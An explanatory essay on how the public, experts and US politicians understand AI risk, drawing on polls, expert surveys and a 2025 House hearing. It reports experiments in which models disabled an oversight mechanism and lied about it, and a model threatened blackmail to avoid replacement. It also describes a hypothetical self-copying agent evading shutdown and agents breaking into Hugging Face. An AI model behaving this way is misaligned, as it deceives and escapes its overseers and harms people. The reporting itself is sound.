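# Public and Political Understanding of AI Risk, and the Scenarios, Exercises and Films Meant to Improve It

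## What is the communication problem about AI risk?

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will cause serious harm, for example through misuse, accidents, job loss or loss of human control. Most of the current debate is about general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Almost a billion people use these systems, and governments have to decide what to require of the companies that build them. Many people who study advanced AI doubt that voters and politicians understand the risks well enough to decide well. Some of them have tried to improve that understanding with written stories about the future, crisis exercises, films and blunt public warnings.

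Many efforts to explain AI risk rely on what science communication researchers call the deficit model. It assumes that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information, and that supplying the information closes the gap. On this model, a legislator who learned what AI researchers know would rate the danger roughly as they do.

### The kinds of AI risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which come from the technology's widespread use. A slightly different division works better for the public debate. Ordinary accidents and loss of control are both malfunctions, but people react to them very differently, and economic disruption is probably the systemic risk that voters think of first.

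Misuse is harm that somebody intends, such as when a fraudster has a model write thousands of personalised scam letters. It could also be much more severe. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon.

In an accident, nobody intends harm and the system does its job badly, as when a chatbot gives a made-up drug dosage and a nurse follows it.

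AI can disrupt the economy even when no one misuses it and it works as its makers hoped. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on an online labour platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. However, national studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, and economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for lost ones.

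Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For example, suppose a company uses an AI agent (a system that acts with little supervision) to manage its data centre. The agent copies itself to rented servers abroad, keeps running there after the company switches off the original, and hides whenever someone looks for it. Some experts think that losing control of a much more capable system could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. In writing on the subject, "existential risk" means the risk of extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

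These kinds of risk can overlap. If a person deliberately instructed a system to escape control, that would be both misuse and loss of control. It still matters which kind people mean when they speak of "AI risk" in general, because a copywriter who fears for her job and a researcher who fears extinction will both say that AI worries them, but they may want very different laws.

### Why loss of control is hard to convey

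Fraud, faulty machines and lost jobs are familiar, so a speaker can explain the AI versions by pointing to the old ones. Loss of control over AI has no close precedent. People usually compare it to nuclear weapons, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, explains where that comparison fails. Nuclear weapons began inside governments, and relatively few actors controlled them. AI is a general-purpose technology that private firms develop and that spreads quickly through other institutions, so its risks come more from the interaction of systems, firms and infrastructure than from a single device. A listener who hears "like nuclear weapons" will picture an arsenal with an owner, and perhaps a treaty to limit it. The other common comparison is with fiction. When a United Nations panel wrote about loss of control in September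 2026, Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* told readers that the term did not mean a science-fiction doomsday.

The warning also concerns systems that nobody has built yet. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. They also described performance as "jagged", meaning that a model may answer graduate-level science questions and then miscount the objects in a picture. A politician who sees a chatbot blunder therefore learns something true about current systems, but not much about those of two years later. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that weak findings in present systems do not refute the theoretical argument, because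 the dangerous behaviour may appear only in systems more capable than those tested so far. This reasoning is sound, but a sceptic can take it as a claim that no experiment could ever count against.

The limited evidence on AI risk is hard to interpret without training. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and self-replication. Three raters judged whether each test measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and gave results that would carry over to real use. They concluded overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence. Uuk and colleagues state explicitly that it is not an estimate of probability, but most readers would take it to mean "unlikely".

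Single experiments raise the same difficulty. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. Specialists caution that most experiments on deception push the model towards deceiving, which leaves open whether it would do so unprompted. Without that caveat, a one-sentence summary of the result sounds like proof that AI lies to escape supervision.

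Specialist reviews can point in opposite directions, so a legislative aide preparing a briefing could cite either side in good faith. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models are starting to show "situational awareness" reliably, for instance by recognising that they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues rate the same property "weakly implausible", a rating that becomes "highly implausible" with stricter scoring and "weakly plausible" with more generous scoring. The reviews differ partly because they count different things as situational awareness. Bengio and colleagues define it by what a system observably does, whereas Uuk and colleagues ask whether a model has real knowledge of itself or merely remembers test questions from its training data.

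By then both may be out of date. The models in the Uuk review date from mid-2025 or earlier, a generation behind the most advanced ones by the time the review appeared, and the February report draws only on evidence published before December 2025. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the scientific panel's findings. In it, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chaired the February report, named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The February report had assessed the risk by the same three factors, and Bengio said all three had now come together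 "in a real system, not a laboratory". The incident was stopped, and the panel does not predict severe loss of control, so its assessment is compatible with the February report's. But an official who had learned the subject in March would have had to relearn part of it in September.

Whether the July break-in was a loss of control depends on the definition. For the UN panel, people have lost control of an autonomous system once they can no longer count on being able to steer it, limit it or shut it down. Uuk and colleagues use the term when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The break-in arguably meets both definitions, but not the February report's, because people regained control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that the lack of an agreed definition may soon confuse policymakers as more of them take up the subject. *Reframing AI Loss of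 Control* (2026) argues that much of the literature never explains what control is, and that humans could lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

Finally, there is no single expert opinion to pass on. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, either because they think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others regard extinction as a real possibility. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. The Federation of American Scientists briefing describes three outlooks behind such expectations: that AI is largely hype, that it is a powerful but "normal" technology which institutions will absorb over decades, and that it is on the way to superintelligence,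 meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The public mostly encounters this dispute through scattered, alarming numbers. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It is unclear from the remark which of the four kinds of risk he had in mind, or how severe an outcome he meant.

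### Four senses of "understanding"

People who complain that the public does not understand AI risk may mean any of four things by "understand": having heard of a risk, knowing the steps and conditions that would lead to it, judging how probable the harm is, or giving it priority over other things they care about. Priority is close to what public opinion researchers call salience, which is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or set priorities, as distinct from what they believe about it.

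Surveys can measure some of these separately. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, with separate questions about how great people thought the existential risk was, how confident they were, and how much priority the world should give to reducing it. It compared the answers on probability with a survey of AI experts, and the answers on priority with polls of the public and of students.

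A good newspaper article can tell people that a risk exists and how it might come about. It is harder to teach them how likely the risk is, because experts disagree. An honest communicator can at most report the range of opinion and the reasons for it. Two people who agree on every fact about AI may still give the risk different priority without either being mistaken, because priority is not a matter of fact.

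Denise, an invented voter, works in a pharmacy in Ohio. She has read about the Hugging Face break-in. She can explain to her brother that training may give an AI system a goal nobody intended, and that this becomes dangerous once the system is capable enough and has access to the right computers. If pressed, she puts the chance of a catastrophe in her children's lifetime at one in ten. In November she votes on the cost of her mother's nursing home. Neither candidate in her district has mentioned AI, and she cannot see how her vote would change what a company in California does. She truthfully tells a pollster that AI worries her and that the cost of living is the issue that matters most to her. Another explanation of how goals go wrong would do little to change her vote, but a candidate with a plan for AI might change it.

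### Who has to understand what

Voters like Denise need the least detail. To take AI risk into account when they vote, they need to know which kind of harm a candidate is talking about, whether the candidate's proposal addresses it, and how the opponent's position differs. For example, a promise to retrain displaced workers may be good, but it does nothing about an AI system that copies itself to foreign servers.

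Legislators and their staff have to turn concerns about AI into legal text. According to the *Playbook*, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the US Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. Whoever drafts such a clause must define loss of control, and the definition may determine whether an event like the July break-in counts. The Federation of American Scientists suggests questions for anyone who brings policymakers a proposal, and staff can ask them without being able to train a model. Who is the relevant actor: a human, a human working with AI, or the AI system itself? What kind of risk does the proposal address, and on what evidence? What evidence would change the proposer's mind, and is it likely to arrive while there is still time to act?

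Observers disagree about how much legislators currently understand. In Prospect's *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026), the columnist recalls Senator Orrin Hatch asking Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook could make money from a free product, and a congressman challenging the head of Google about an iPhone, which Google does not make. These anecdotes are eight years old and do not concern AI risk. By the autumn of 2026, Congress had at least heard the warnings. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the alarm after Anthropic insiders said that AI could end humanity. Days later, eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported little agreement on whether or how to intervene. In December, the Associated Press still expected an "uphill battle" for Democrats who wanted guardrails, because Congress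 legislates slowly and President Trump was hostile to anything that might hinder the industry.

Senior officials, meaning ministers and the heads of agencies and security services, have more practical questions. In a crisis they may have only hours to decide, and they need to know who has the authority to order a system offline, whom to call at the company, and whether the company's account of events is credible. Before a crisis, they have to divide staff and money between risks. Uuk and colleagues write that officials who overrate the risk of losing control of AI may neglect more immediate, easily measured harms, while those who underrate it may find that protective measures lag behind the technology. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants governments to be able to test AI systems and interpret technical claims themselves. It also wants them to track a few early-warning signs,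 such as how long AI can work on its own, and decide in advance how to respond to changes in them.

A technical report serves some of these audiences better than others, and the makers of other formats claim that each adds something it lacks. A scenario is a step-by-step account of how events could unfold, which may or may not be a forecast. Bengio and colleagues included four from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ranging from stagnation to a sharp acceleration of AI progress, to help policymakers see the range of possible outcomes. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario in the field, instead describes the arrival of superintelligence in close detail. In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers in a fictional crisis while a facilitator guides the discussion. Organisers value these exercises because officials have to make decisions with too little information,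 and may discover that nobody in the room has the authority they were counting on. Documentary makers hope to reach people who would never open a technical report, and to let them see and hear the researchers and executives who build AI say what they fear from it.

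## How do the views of experts, the public and politicians differ?

On most questions, ordinary Americans worry more about AI than people who work on it do, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the public underrated the risk. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked both groups the same questions for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. They surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 US-based AI experts between August and October. The experts had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences.

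| Share who said that | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| they are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| they are highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| they are highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
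| they are highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| they want more control over AI's use in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

Experts and the public differ most on AI's benefits and its effect on jobs, and hardly at all on false information and bias. About six in ten adults and 56% of the experts worried more that government regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far. The public was generally more pessimistic about jobs, but 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, perhaps because experts follow self-driving vehicles more closely.

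This suggests that the public is not complacent, but it does not show that people are well informed, since they can be pessimistic for poor reasons. A third of the adults also could not say whether AI would help or harm them.

The expert figures also need care, because they describe only the people who answered, and views differed between groups of experts. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, but only 36% of the women did. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. People who choose a career in AI may also be more hopeful about it than equally knowledgeable people who do not. None of the questions in the table is about loss of control or extinction, although the complaint about public understanding is mostly about those risks.

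Pew has since polled the public again. The Washington Stand's *Americans’ Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026), an article on an advocacy group's news site, reports that 16% of respondents expected a positive effect. We can't tell from that figure alone whether experts' views have changed too.

### What Americans worried about in 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on telephone interviews with 1,397 US adults between 19 and 23 March 2026. It found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI, 55% thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 70% thought it would reduce the number of jobs. Yet only 30% of those in work were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. Psychologists call this psychological distance, the sense that an event is remote or will happen to other people. *Voters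 see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported a similar pattern from a Fox News poll of voters in April. Those who said AI hurt American job creation outnumbered those who said it helped by 35 percentage points, but the difference was 5 points when the question was about people's daily lives.

The March poll is also a rough check on the deficit model. Quinnipiac asked people how much they felt they knew about AI. Half of those who said "a great deal" were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew "hardly anything". The first group was also more likely to be very excited, by 12% to 3%. People who consider themselves knowledgeable therefore seem to have stronger feelings about AI in both directions. But the first group is only about 200 people, and nobody tested what they knew. Pew's conference speakers, who presumably know much more, were far less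 worried than the public. Greater knowledge does not seem to make people consistently more or less worried.

In September, after a month of warnings about AI agents, the Quinnipiac University Poll published a second survey under the same title. Asked to choose between two fears, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The public therefore fears misuse more than loss of control, but many people worry about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

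Most of these worried people do not want to abolish the technology. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 35.6% thought its benefits would make it irresponsible *not* to create it. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred that they slow down.

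### Believing in extinction and voting on something else

Such concern does not necessarily affect how people vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the online magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two.

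Of the 3,008 respondents, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2%, or some 60 people, who thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue. Another 4% named AI as a top issue but did not think extinction likely.

| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI likely | about 2% | 25% | 27% |
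| Extinction from AI not likely, or unsure | about 4% | about 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Among voters who thought extinction likely, 2 in 27 (about 7%) put AI in their top two issues, compared with 4 in 73 (about 5%) of everyone else. These figures are rounded, so the difference may not be real (the 2 in 27 could be anything from 1 to 3 in 27). At most, expecting AI to end humanity made these voters slightly more likely to treat it as a voting issue. About two thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two must have had something else in mind, quite possibly jobs.

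The poll's headline, that these voters "don't care", overstates the result. Voters could pick only their top two issues, so someone who ranks AI third would be counted as not caring. Others, like Denise in her pharmacy, may worry but see no way for their vote to matter. Still, it is strange to expect human extinction and rank two other problems above it, and I suspect that many of the 27% hold the belief only loosely.

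Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs offered another explanation, that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. They pointed out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most present. This fits their explanation, but it compares industries rather than the same voters before and after AI reached them.

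### "Could", "likely" and "one day"

The Argument's 27% is low by the standards of 2026. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, just after the Anthropic insiders' warnings. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted Politico's summary that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), published by the conservative outlet Blaze Media, gave the breakdown. Seventeen per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

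The 63% is the sum of all three answers. Without the "moderate" group it falls to 37%, and 17% expect the end of humanity. An editor could have put any of these numbers in a headline without misreporting the data. They all come from the same responses to the same question and differ only in the cut-off.

Question wording has a similar effect across different polls. An older YouGov survey asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 about concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, 73% were concerned.

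| What respondents said | Share of Americans | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | Politico's poll, in The Blaze, September 2026 |
| They are concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov, older poll |
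| There is at least a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity | 37% | Politico's poll, in The Blaze, September 2026 |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | The Argument, May–June 2026 |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Politico's poll, in The Blaze, September 2026 |

A person who puts the chance of a disaster at 1% can agree that it "could" happen. Agreeing that something "could potentially threaten" humanity requires even less, because humanity might survive the threat. Most people take "likely" to mean roughly an even chance or better, although respondents set their own threshold. "One day" sets no deadline, so someone who expects a safe century and trouble afterwards can still say yes. "Concerned" describes a feeling, and people can reasonably feel concerned about an improbable disaster if it is bad enough.

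Denise, who put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, would tell Quinnipiac that she was concerned and might well tell Politico that the risk was moderate, but she would not tell The Argument that extinction was likely. She would therefore count as alarmed in two polls and unalarmed in the third without having changed her mind.

Summaries blur these distinctions further. The Argument reported in its own headline that voters think AI "could" end humanity, although they had said this was likely. In Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, a columnist summed up a Yahoo and YouGov poll by writing that most Americans think AI "will" destroy humanity one day, a much stronger claim than "could".

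Poll results depend on the answers offered as well as the question. In March, Quinnipiac found Americans opposed to an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults about new data centres in their area and found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% choosing "neither", which Annenberg had offered as an answer. The questions were not identical, but the middle option probably explains much of the 16-point difference in opposition.

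Wording does not explain all the differences between these polls. The Argument surveyed registered voters before the break-in at Hugging Face, while the September polls covered all adults after weeks of alarming news. Opinion may have changed in between.

### Other countries

Politico's poll also covered Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, with more than 2,000 respondents in each. Irtafax's Ukrainian-language article *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55% and 65% of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so the American 63% is near the top of a narrow range. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or non-existent.

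Americans stand out more for their certainty. In the United States, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across all six countries. If that is a simple average, the other five countries averaged about 11%.

Support for a pause in developing more advanced models varied even less, from 45% to 51%, with 48% in the United States. Support for carrying on ranged from 31% in the United States to 40%. Here too the wording may have helped one side or the other. Choosing a pause also meant agreeing that AI was already advanced enough, and choosing to carry on meant agreeing that better models would bring humanity great benefits. Neither answer fitted someone who expected great benefits but still wanted a pause.

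Party mattered more in the United States than in Europe or Canada, but it affected policy preferences more than beliefs about the danger. According to The Blaze, which sorted respondents by their 2024 vote, 17% on both the right and the left thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But 58% of the left wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue, compared with 44% and 40% of the right. Irtafax reports that nearly half of Trump voters thought the country should not fall behind others in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. This suggests that voters who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about whether a rival such as China is a greater danger.

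### How far the experts disagree

The experts Pew surveyed were more optimistic than the public, but experts disagree so widely that an average is a poor summary of their views. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about extinction in several ways. In one version, researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

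The mean is well above the median because a large minority of researchers are worried. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% for the mean to reach 16.2%. A journalist could accurately report both that the typical AI researcher sees a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe and that many researchers see a chance of one in four or more.

The median researcher's estimate is also hard to match to the answers in public polls. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might tell Quinnipiac they are "very concerned", but would surely not tell The Argument that extinction is likely. On that question the public again looks more pessimistic than the experts, if the 27% of voters meant what they said. The comparison is rough because the voters chose a word, the researchers gave a number, and the surveys were three years apart.

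The audience at the Harvard book talk in March 2026, who had a strong interest in the subject, answered a similar question before the event began. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times that of the researchers. They had chosen to attend a talk about AI and extinction, which probably explains most of the difference. Other factors may also have contributed, since the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges to tick instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

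Experts disagree about what AI will be able to do as well as about its dangers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts. The institute asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 81%, and another quarter said 30%. The median expert still expected AI's effect on society by 2040 to match that of a "technology of the century".

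Wording seems to affect experts' answers too. The same review reports that AI researchers in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (roughly, AI that outperforms human workers at every task). Their answers were substantially different when the survey asked about "full automation", a similar idea.

On harms short of extinction, a recent group of experts was much more pessimistic than Pew's results would suggest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts from several countries rated 24 risks over three rounds. Participants in such studies typically see a summary of the group's answers after each round and may revise their own. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if the world carried on as usual.

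The threshold for "catastrophic" was fairly low here. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would losses of more than $100 billion, which one very bad cyberattack or a financial crash could cause. This makes the result easier to reconcile with Pew's, because an expert can expect AI to do the country good overall and still see a one-in-ten chance of a $100 billion disaster. The two studies also recruited different people, and a long study of AI risk may attract experts who already take the risks seriously.

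The experts thought precautions would help a good deal. With measures they considered pragmatic, only five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for acting. The public may not find that reassuring, since 74% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

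### Officials and their staff

Much less evidence exists about politicians, and it is too weak to support firm claims about what national legislators believe. The most detailed survey is three years old and covers local government. A newer survey of congressional aides covered who should regulate AI but not how dangerous it is. Another, of senior national security figures, covered loss of control but had only 111 respondents. None of these surveys separately estimates how likely members of Congress think any of the four kinds of AI risk are.

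In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials from counties, towns and cities twice, with 524 respondents in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in spring 2023, after it. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. In 2023, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. The officials' answers in 2023 were much closer to those Pew got from the public than to those it got from experts, though the questions covered different periods.

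Most of these officials expected familiar harms. Eighty-three per cent predicted more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 59% more political polarisation. They were less sure about international affairs, and about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the chance of war between great powers.

Hatz and colleagues also asked whether the officials would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position. Fifty-two per cent said no and 30% said yes. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring politicians' understanding, but it measures only their confidence, and officials who feel well informed may be wrong. Most also had no pressing reason to learn, since 57% thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

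Their support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%, despite their doubts about their own knowledge. As in Politico's poll of voters, respondents from different parties saw similar risks but differed more about remedies.

The people who draft laws in Congress are often aides in their twenties. In a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey described in HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, 57% of the aides who responded wanted a combination of federal and state rules for AI, while 37% wanted federal rules alone, the approach President Trump favoured. The two parties' aides gave almost identical answers. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (February 2026) puts the total number of aides at 12,000, but neither account includes the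 number who took part.

Annenberg asked the public a related question in February and March: should the federal government or the states take the lead in regulating AI? Fifty-two per cent chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure. Respondents could not choose a mixture, so the results don't show that aides are friendlier to the states than voters are. The third who were unsure may be the more telling result, since many people who are worried about AI have no settled view on which government should deal with it.

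The national security survey deals most directly with loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran it from 30 April to 15 July 2026, and Mauro (2026) summarises the results in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and people from the executive and legislative branches, and 93% had worked on AI policy. Most expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) within a few years. Over half said that the risk of humans losing control of AI, with potentially catastrophic results, was at or above the level they considered acceptable.

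We can't tell from this how large they think the risk is. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and believes the true figure is one in a thousand would give the same answer as someone who would accept 5% and believes it is 30%. Almost all members of the group had also already worked on AI policy, so their views may not be representative of politicians who work on other subjects.

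Seventy percent of the group said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons being developed. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who spoke at the survey's launch, was surprised by how strongly they agreed. In her experience, people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory agree much less, so officials who consulted them would become less certain.

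## Does poor understanding lead to poor policy?

A legislature that misunderstands AI risk could go wrong in several ways. Its members may see no reason to act because they hear so little about the subject from voters. If they lack technical staff, they may have to take a developer's word for what its systems do. They may treat an unfamiliar danger as a version of a familiar one, such as competition with China, or write rules that address only the most recent harm in the news. There are American examples of each since 2025. It is hard to tell how much these failures matter, because lobbying, party strategy and the difficulty of passing any federal law could produce the same inaction even if members of Congress understood the risk well.

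### The hearing of 25 June 2025

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a 100-minute hearing on AI. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is a good record of what the committee's members knew at the time. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by saying that the country was in a new Cold War with AI at its centre.

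Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, then played a clip from *The Matrix*. He told the committee that it showed the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army, which he called a form of artificial general intelligence. He added that China was making an all-out push to dominate that technology, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". Within a few sentences, the threat he described had changed from uncontrolled AI to AI controlled by Beijing. If the danger is a Chinese lead, the United States should build faster, but if the danger is loss of control, building faster may make it worse. Krishnamoorthi's proposed remedy was more consistent than his argument, since he wanted neither American nor Chinese systems released until people knew they were safe.

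Four of the fourteen members who spoke asked about AI systems acting against the wishes of their makers or users. Much of this discussion concerned laboratory tests. Clark described one in which Anthropic made its model Claude Opus 4 an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major developer behaved similarly when tested, and that Anthropic had produced the behaviour in an extreme situation and had not seen it in the real world.

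Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, understood the main points. He stressed that this was an experiment and knew that the model had resisted being turned off despite clear instructions. But he then worried that his own computer might turn against him and use his banking data, which goes well beyond what the test showed. Krishnamoorthi asked about a different test, in which a model could let a man die to avoid being replaced. Clark answered that models sometimes took such actions in extreme circumstances. Krishnamoorthi replied, "So the answer is yes," and Clark agreed, which was accurate but left out the qualifications.

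Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, explained fairly well for a layman that modern AI differs from ordinary software because no programmer writes each rule and the system in effect works out its own. He also understood that AI might soon do its own research and development, in ways that people could not always control. But he asked how America could harness this while denying it to China, and what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall replied that the danger starts once a system can build its own successors, which would be as true in California as in Beijing. Moran said he absolutely agreed, and concluded that "we have to win this race".

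Dusty Johnson of South Dakota responded similarly. He suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", concluded that America had to win, and asked where it should put its data centres. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement on the most dangerous uses of AI, but was much less worried about whether Americans would follow its norms. "You are all doing that on your own," he told the witnesses. "The concern is China." About a year later, though, an American company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

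Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, saw the point most clearly. She asked whether a loss of control by any nation, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with. By then she had used her five minutes on agency budgets and infrastructure, so she asked for written answers, and no witness answered aloud.

These members had heard the warnings, and several could explain them, but most had not applied them to American systems. The setting may partly explain this, since the committee exists to deal with China, and a science committee might have had a different conversation. Fear of China is also not necessarily a misunderstanding, because someone who knows the technical arguments well can still think a Chinese lead is the greater danger. But that view depends on claims that deserved some scrutiny. For example, Mahnken said he suspected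 that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. He offered no evidence, and no member asked for any.

### Relying on the developer

Dunn put the obvious question about the blackmail test to Anthropic, which had run it: "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it openly, increasingly with the government. He added that severe risks could come from Chinese models, because Americans would not hear about their failures. Dunn said only that he was not sure he felt a lot better. Clark's answer was poor, because publishing a test result alerts Congress to a problem but does not fix it. A member with a technical adviser might have asked how often the model resorted to blackmail and what Anthropic had changed since.

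Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require outside verification. Clark thought it was too early, because experts first had to design the tests and agree on them. When Khanna asked who would design them, Clark said that companies did this with government bodies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. Clark may have been right on both points, and he had asked Congress to invest in more federal testing. Still, he was advising legislators on when to regulate his own company, and neither of the other witnesses came from a body that does its own model testing.

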